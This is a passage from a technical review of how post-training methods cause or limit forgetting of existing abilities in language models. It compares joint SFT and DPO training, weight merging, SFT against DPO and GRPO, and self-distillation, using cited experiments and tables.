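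ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT are two methods for training on both the preference and SFT objectives. ALRIGHT uses preference data for each update with probability $\lambda$ and SFT data otherwise, and it provably approaches the balance set by $\lambda$. MAXRIGHT updates whichever objective has the larger weighted gap from its own best value. Both need little more computation than training in sequence, whereas computing both losses at every step made training more than 50% slower.

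The team compared the methods on Llama 3 8B, using GPT-4's example answers for SFT and a version of Anthropic's conversations for DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with responses from the conversation dataset. The three figures in each cell are for training with 25%, 50% and 75% DPO.

| Method | MMLU | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
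| Both losses at every step | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

Every form of joint training scored at least 18 points higher in chat than sequential training. MMLU scores changed much less and did not always improve, although Fernando and colleagues describe a consistent improvement. These scores are several points above those in other studies of Llama 3 8B, which suggests a different test set-up.

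Joint training can keep using SFT data that covers mathematics and code, whereas a likelihood term repeats only the chosen responses, which may contain neither. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they mixed pretraining text into RLHF. But Fernando and colleagues measured only chat and MMLU, so they did not show that joint training prevents the losses in school mathematics.

### Merging finished models

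After training, developers can try to recover a lost ability by averaging the weights of two or more models. The models normally need to have the same design and to have been trained from the same starting model, because otherwise weights in the same position may do different things in each model.

Hugging Face used merging to restore SmolLM3's score on RULER, the test of long inputs. The developers first averaged versions of the model saved during anchored preference optimisation. They then combined the result with an earlier model that handled long inputs well:

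$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{APO}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{long}}$$

This moves each weight a tenth of the way towards the long-input model. Hugging Face reports that these proportions worked best and restored the base model's RULER score on inputs up to 128,000 tokens. Such a small move could plausibly preserve most of the chat gain, for the same reason that stopping slightly early does in the simple model above.

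The SmolLM3 case shows that a developer can recover an ability without more training, but it is only indirect evidence about DPO, since most of the loss probably came from an earlier stage. Merging also requires a model that still has the lost ability, and the developer has to know which ability was lost. Another difficulty, according to Fernando and colleagues, is that nobody knows how the weights used to average separately trained SFT and RLHF models relate to the best balance between the two objectives.

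### Which repairs keep the gain

A useful repair reduces the harm by more than it reduces the gain. Pang and colleagues' likelihood term clearly improved the trained skill, and joint training raised chat scores without a clear drop in MMLU scores. Anchored losses can do better than DPO when the variant suits the data. SmolLM3's merge is a promising way to reverse a known drop in performance. There is too little evidence to tell whether DPO-Positive does more than restrain training.

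Low learning rates, early stopping and heavy penalties may reduce side effects only by weakening the training. NVIDIA's restrained DPO stage, for example, changes scores so little that it has few side effects to repair. A developer can test whether a method does more than weaken training by comparing its model with one trained by ordinary DPO and stopped at the same chat score, to see which has kept more of its other abilities.

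## Whether supervised fine-tuning alone avoids losses

SFT can weaken abilities that a model already has, and in direct comparisons it usually does more damage than DPO or reinforcement learning, although the case for stopping at SFT assumes that imitation is safer. Olmo 3, for example, got worse on all ten tests after further SFT, and SFT on its preference data also made it more sycophantic. Most of the evidence comes from models that could already follow instructions before the extra SFT, so it applies less directly to a developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model once and then stops.

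### Imitating another model's answers

In 2026, researchers looking for ways to control untrustworthy AI models fine-tuned several "student" language models on answers written by other "teacher" models. The students included Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for each student on its teacher's replies to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests, then gave the student 200 problems from each of four tests.

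The student models mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some became much worse at MATH-500 and olympiad problems. The loss varied greatly from one pair of models to another and was larger on harder problems. The training seemed to harm extended reasoning more than knowledge, since an MMLU answer is a single token and a hard mathematics problem takes a long chain of reasoning. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference.

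Copying a weak teacher explains only part of this. The Qwen students also lost ability when they copied stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers fitted a line relating each student's loss to the gap between its score and its teacher's. The line predicts a substantial loss when the two score equally, and no loss only when the teacher scores about 13 points higher. It is a rough guide because it depends heavily on the Llama models. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.39.

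The unfamiliarity of the text also explains little of the harm. Answers to which the students assigned lower probability did only slightly more harm. The students assigned lower probability to lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher than to chat answers, but training on the lists did much less harm.

The researchers favour the explanation that SFT pushes the student into a style of reasoning it uses badly. Qwen models normally set out their mathematics with formulas and headings, but stopped after copying Llama 3.1 8B. A short round of SFT on chat answers the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its mathematical ability. Starting a Qwen student's solution with some of its old text also helped. In another test, the team trained students on a mixture of the students' own answers, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's, labelled "mode B". The students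 lost ability only in mode B.

These results suggest that SFT mostly changed how the students reasoned and left the underlying skills in place. But the students did not always recover fully. Giving a damaged Qwen model 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap with the original but did not close it. Llama 70B did badly in both modes when the team updated all its weights instead of an adapter.

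This kind of loss matters for imitation-only training because many SFT datasets contain other models' answers, which make up much of the Hermes 4 dataset. However, the experiment used only general chat data, while the Hermes developers used millions of examples with long reasoning, which may be enough for a model to learn to reason well in the new style.

### SFT and DPO compared directly

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *CapTrack*. They further trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, all already able to follow instructions, on mixtures of general and either legal or medical data. They then measured how each model's results changed from the original's on tests built from 28 benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and the ability to carry out instructions.

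SFT caused larger losses than DPO. In an experiment with matched training conditions, SFT lowered scores by an average of 12.66% and DPO by 2.71%. DPO's loss was similar in the main experiment (2.43%), which used different data, so the difference in data explains little of DPO's advantage. Running DPO after SFT also reversed some of the losses. In the legal experiment, SFT lowered the Llama models' instruction-following scores by 13.5%, and DPO brought them back to within 1.7% of the original scores.

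The averages should be read with care because they count changes in style as losses. SFT made Gemma's answers 39% less wordy and Llama's 36% less, which some users would welcome. DPO caused losses too, making the Llama models about 7% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. But SFT also did clear harm, lowering the Llama models' reasoning scores by 8.2%, compared with 1.2% for DPO, and their scores in other languages by up to 29.4%. The Qwen models lost much less reasoning ability than the Llama and Gemma models.

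Standard tests can miss such losses. One 80B Qwen model trained on legal data gained slightly on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

A narrower experiment used the same model, data and training settings for both methods. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model to rewrite gloomy explanations of bad events more constructively, such as turning "this failure proves I'm worthless" into an account of a difficult situation. SFT used only the chosen rewrites, while DPO also used the rejected ones. Another model, Qwen 3.5-9B, scored the results from 1 to 5.

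| Quality | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier explanation of the cause | 4.153 | 4.233 | 4.653 |
| Avoiding catastrophic language | 3.900 | 4.015 | 4.220 |
| Constructive coping | 3.513 | 3.658 | 4.208 |
| Coherence | 4.732 | 4.542 | 4.816 |

Zhou and colleagues call the fall in coherence after SFT catastrophic forgetting, which means losing old abilities while learning new ones. They credit DPO's reference model with preventing it. But they measured the coherence of the rewrites, so the experiment shows that SFT made one part of the trained task worse. They did not test whether the model forgot anything else. The judge's scores agree well with human ratings overall (a rank correlation of 0.83), but the task is narrow and the coherence differences are small.

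The identical settings may also have favoured DPO. Developers usually give the two methods very different learning rates, so the same settings may not suit both.

The commercial example of *Thomson* is consistent with DPO's milder effects. Its developers used DPO with an SFT term, weighted separately for each dataset. In the first of two DPO stages, coding scores fell by 2.9% and writing scores by 3.3%, while multilingual scores rose by 9.1% and reasoning scores by 5.1%. Some of the preference pairs were meant to restore abilities that earlier training had weakened, so part of the improvement was probably recovery. These results are also not independent of CapTrack's, because the two teams overlap and the *Thomson* developers used CapTrack to measure the changes.

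### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They used each method to train dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, varying the settings, and then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. The GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on six tests of existing abilities, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. The SFT models lost more as they got better at the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

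The team looked for a measurement that would predict the losses without testing every old ability. The best was the KL divergence between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau,\;y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

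This divergence is the average fall in the log probability of answers that the old model would have written. Two models can be equally accurate on the new task but have very different divergences. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C.

| Model | A | B | C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After rewarding any right answer | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
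| After imitating a teacher that always answers B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time. The first has kept the old model's preference for A, while the second has lost it without any gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the first kind because it starts from answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning finds the fully correct model closest to the one it started from. Their proof measures closeness by the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the new model's answers.

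They tested the measure most thoroughly on a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing ($R^2 = 0.96$), while the size of the changes to its weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

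The small network also showed that imitation need not cause forgetting. When the team used SFT on the correct labels they had calculated would require the least divergence, the network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of answers to imitate therefore mattered more than the loss function.

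Other experiments support the main comparison but cast doubt on the measure. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average loss on the others. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points. The SFT examples came from Llama 3.3 70B. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Task trained | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
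|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

SFT on Countdown also hurt the same model's chat performance, reducing its AlpacaEval win rate from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO the rate was 42.0%. Such extreme losses partly reflect the narrow training. Developers normally use a broad mixture of examples for SFT, so that the model is still trained on other tasks.

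Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one case, SFT on a Qwen model's own answers changed it less than SFT on the 70B model's answers (a divergence of 3.0 against 9.2) but caused a larger loss in other abilities (14.0 points against 11.9). In *GFT* (2026), however, SFT again produced the largest divergence and substantial forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the original model.

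### Whether the explanation extends to DPO

Ordinary DPO does not sample answers during training, so this explanation may not apply to it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues used the science questions to compare four methods that differed in whether the model wrote its own training answers and whether training pushed it away from wrong ones.

| Method | Model writes new answers during training | Pushes away from wrong answers | Forgetting |
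|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Reinforcement on correct answers only | Yes | No | Little |
| SFT | No | No | More |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Similar to SFT |

SimPO, the closest of these methods to DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so learning from rejected answers was not enough to protect the model. DPO might still do better because it uses a reference model, which SimPO lacks. The rejected answers in this test also came from another model, which could have made training with SimPO harder.

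DPO's reference model does not guarantee a small divergence from the old model either. Ren and Sutherland found that many kinds of response became less probable during DPO, and the divergence rises whenever the old model's likely answers become less probable. A penalty for moving away from the old model may not be the main protection against forgetting. In most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO caused just as little forgetting without its KL penalty.

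CapTrack shows that DPO can forget much less than SFT, and in its smaller test of GRPO, average forgetting was similar to DPO's. But neither result shows that DPO forgets less for the same reason as reinforcement learning. Online DPO is closer to the conditions in *RL's Razor* because the model keeps writing new answers during training. Yet Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on chat prompts sharply reduced mathematics scores, so training on new answers does not protect an ability when the reward favours changes that harm it.

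### SFT on a model's own answers

If the source of the answers matters so much, a developer could keep SFT and change the answers the model trains on. The simplest way is to have the model answer each prompt several times before training, then train it on the correct answers. Chen and colleagues found that this still caused severe forgetting. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more training.

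SFT worked much better when the current model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. It reached about the same or higher accuracy on the new task, with little or no forgetting. This takes less computation than generating answers at every step, but it requires a way to check which answers are correct, and the model must already be able to produce some correct ones.

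Self-distillation is meant to remove those requirements. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes a demonstration. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. The model can thus learn from somebody else's example while training on its own text. In their experiments, models trained this way learned new tasks better than those trained with SFT and forgot substantially less.

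It also avoids retraining on old data. Fernando and colleagues tried to limit forgetting by training on SFT and preference data together, but *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that past training data may be unavailable. People often face this problem when they adapt a model that another company trained.

In a related method, SDPO, the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt instead of a demonstration. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO balanced new learning against forgetting better than GRPO in training on programming problems. Models trained with ordinary SFT on the teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more.

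Later experiments were less favourable to SDPO. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. SDPO with a frozen teacher at first learned more than GRPO, scoring 56.4% on mathematics against 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. With a frequently updated teacher, SDPO's scores fell almost to zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

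Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method teaches at once. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, while self-distillation gives the student a target at every token, including tokens that reflect the teacher's formatting habits or mistakes. If the teacher is updated from the student, it can pass the same faults back to the student. Their criticism applies most directly to SDPO, and they did not test the version that learns from demonstrations. But their work shows that a model can still forget badly when it trains on its own text.

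### Comparisons at equal gain

Training that changes a model less usually causes less forgetting, so a fair comparison must also consider how much the model learned from each method. When Thede and colleagues limited the changes from SFT by using smaller LoRA adapters, or by merging the trained model with the original, forgetting fell, but so did the gain on legal tasks.

| Comparison | Training data | Gain on the new task |
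|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO in *CapTrack* | Matched in the controlled experiment | Not matched |
| SFT and DPO for Zhou and colleagues' rewrites | Same chosen answers; DPO also used rejected ones | Larger with DPO |
| SFT and GRPO in *RL's Razor* | Same prompts, different answers | Matched |
| SFT and GRPO in *Retaining by Doing* | Same tasks, different answers | Larger with SFT in three of six cases |

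None of these comparisons matches the two methods on data, computation and gain at once. Ganguly and colleagues gave DPO and further SFT the same computation when training models to write logic programs, but they measured performance only on reasoning problems like those in training.

The strongest evidence against SFT therefore comes from the comparison with reinforcement learning, where models trained with GRPO forgot less even when both groups had learned equally well. For DPO, the rewriting experiment shows that a larger gain need not come with lower coherence. However, no experiment on this scale has compared forgetting after SFT and DPO when both produced the same gain.

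When the researchers who trained models on other models' answers used DPO instead of SFT, the student models did not lose ability, but they also learned less. In one test, the chosen responses were in pirate speech and the rejected ones in ordinary English, but a 30B Qwen model did not learn to talk like a pirate. With a lower $\beta$, it sometimes did, but it also sometimes answered with only repeated brackets and asterisks.
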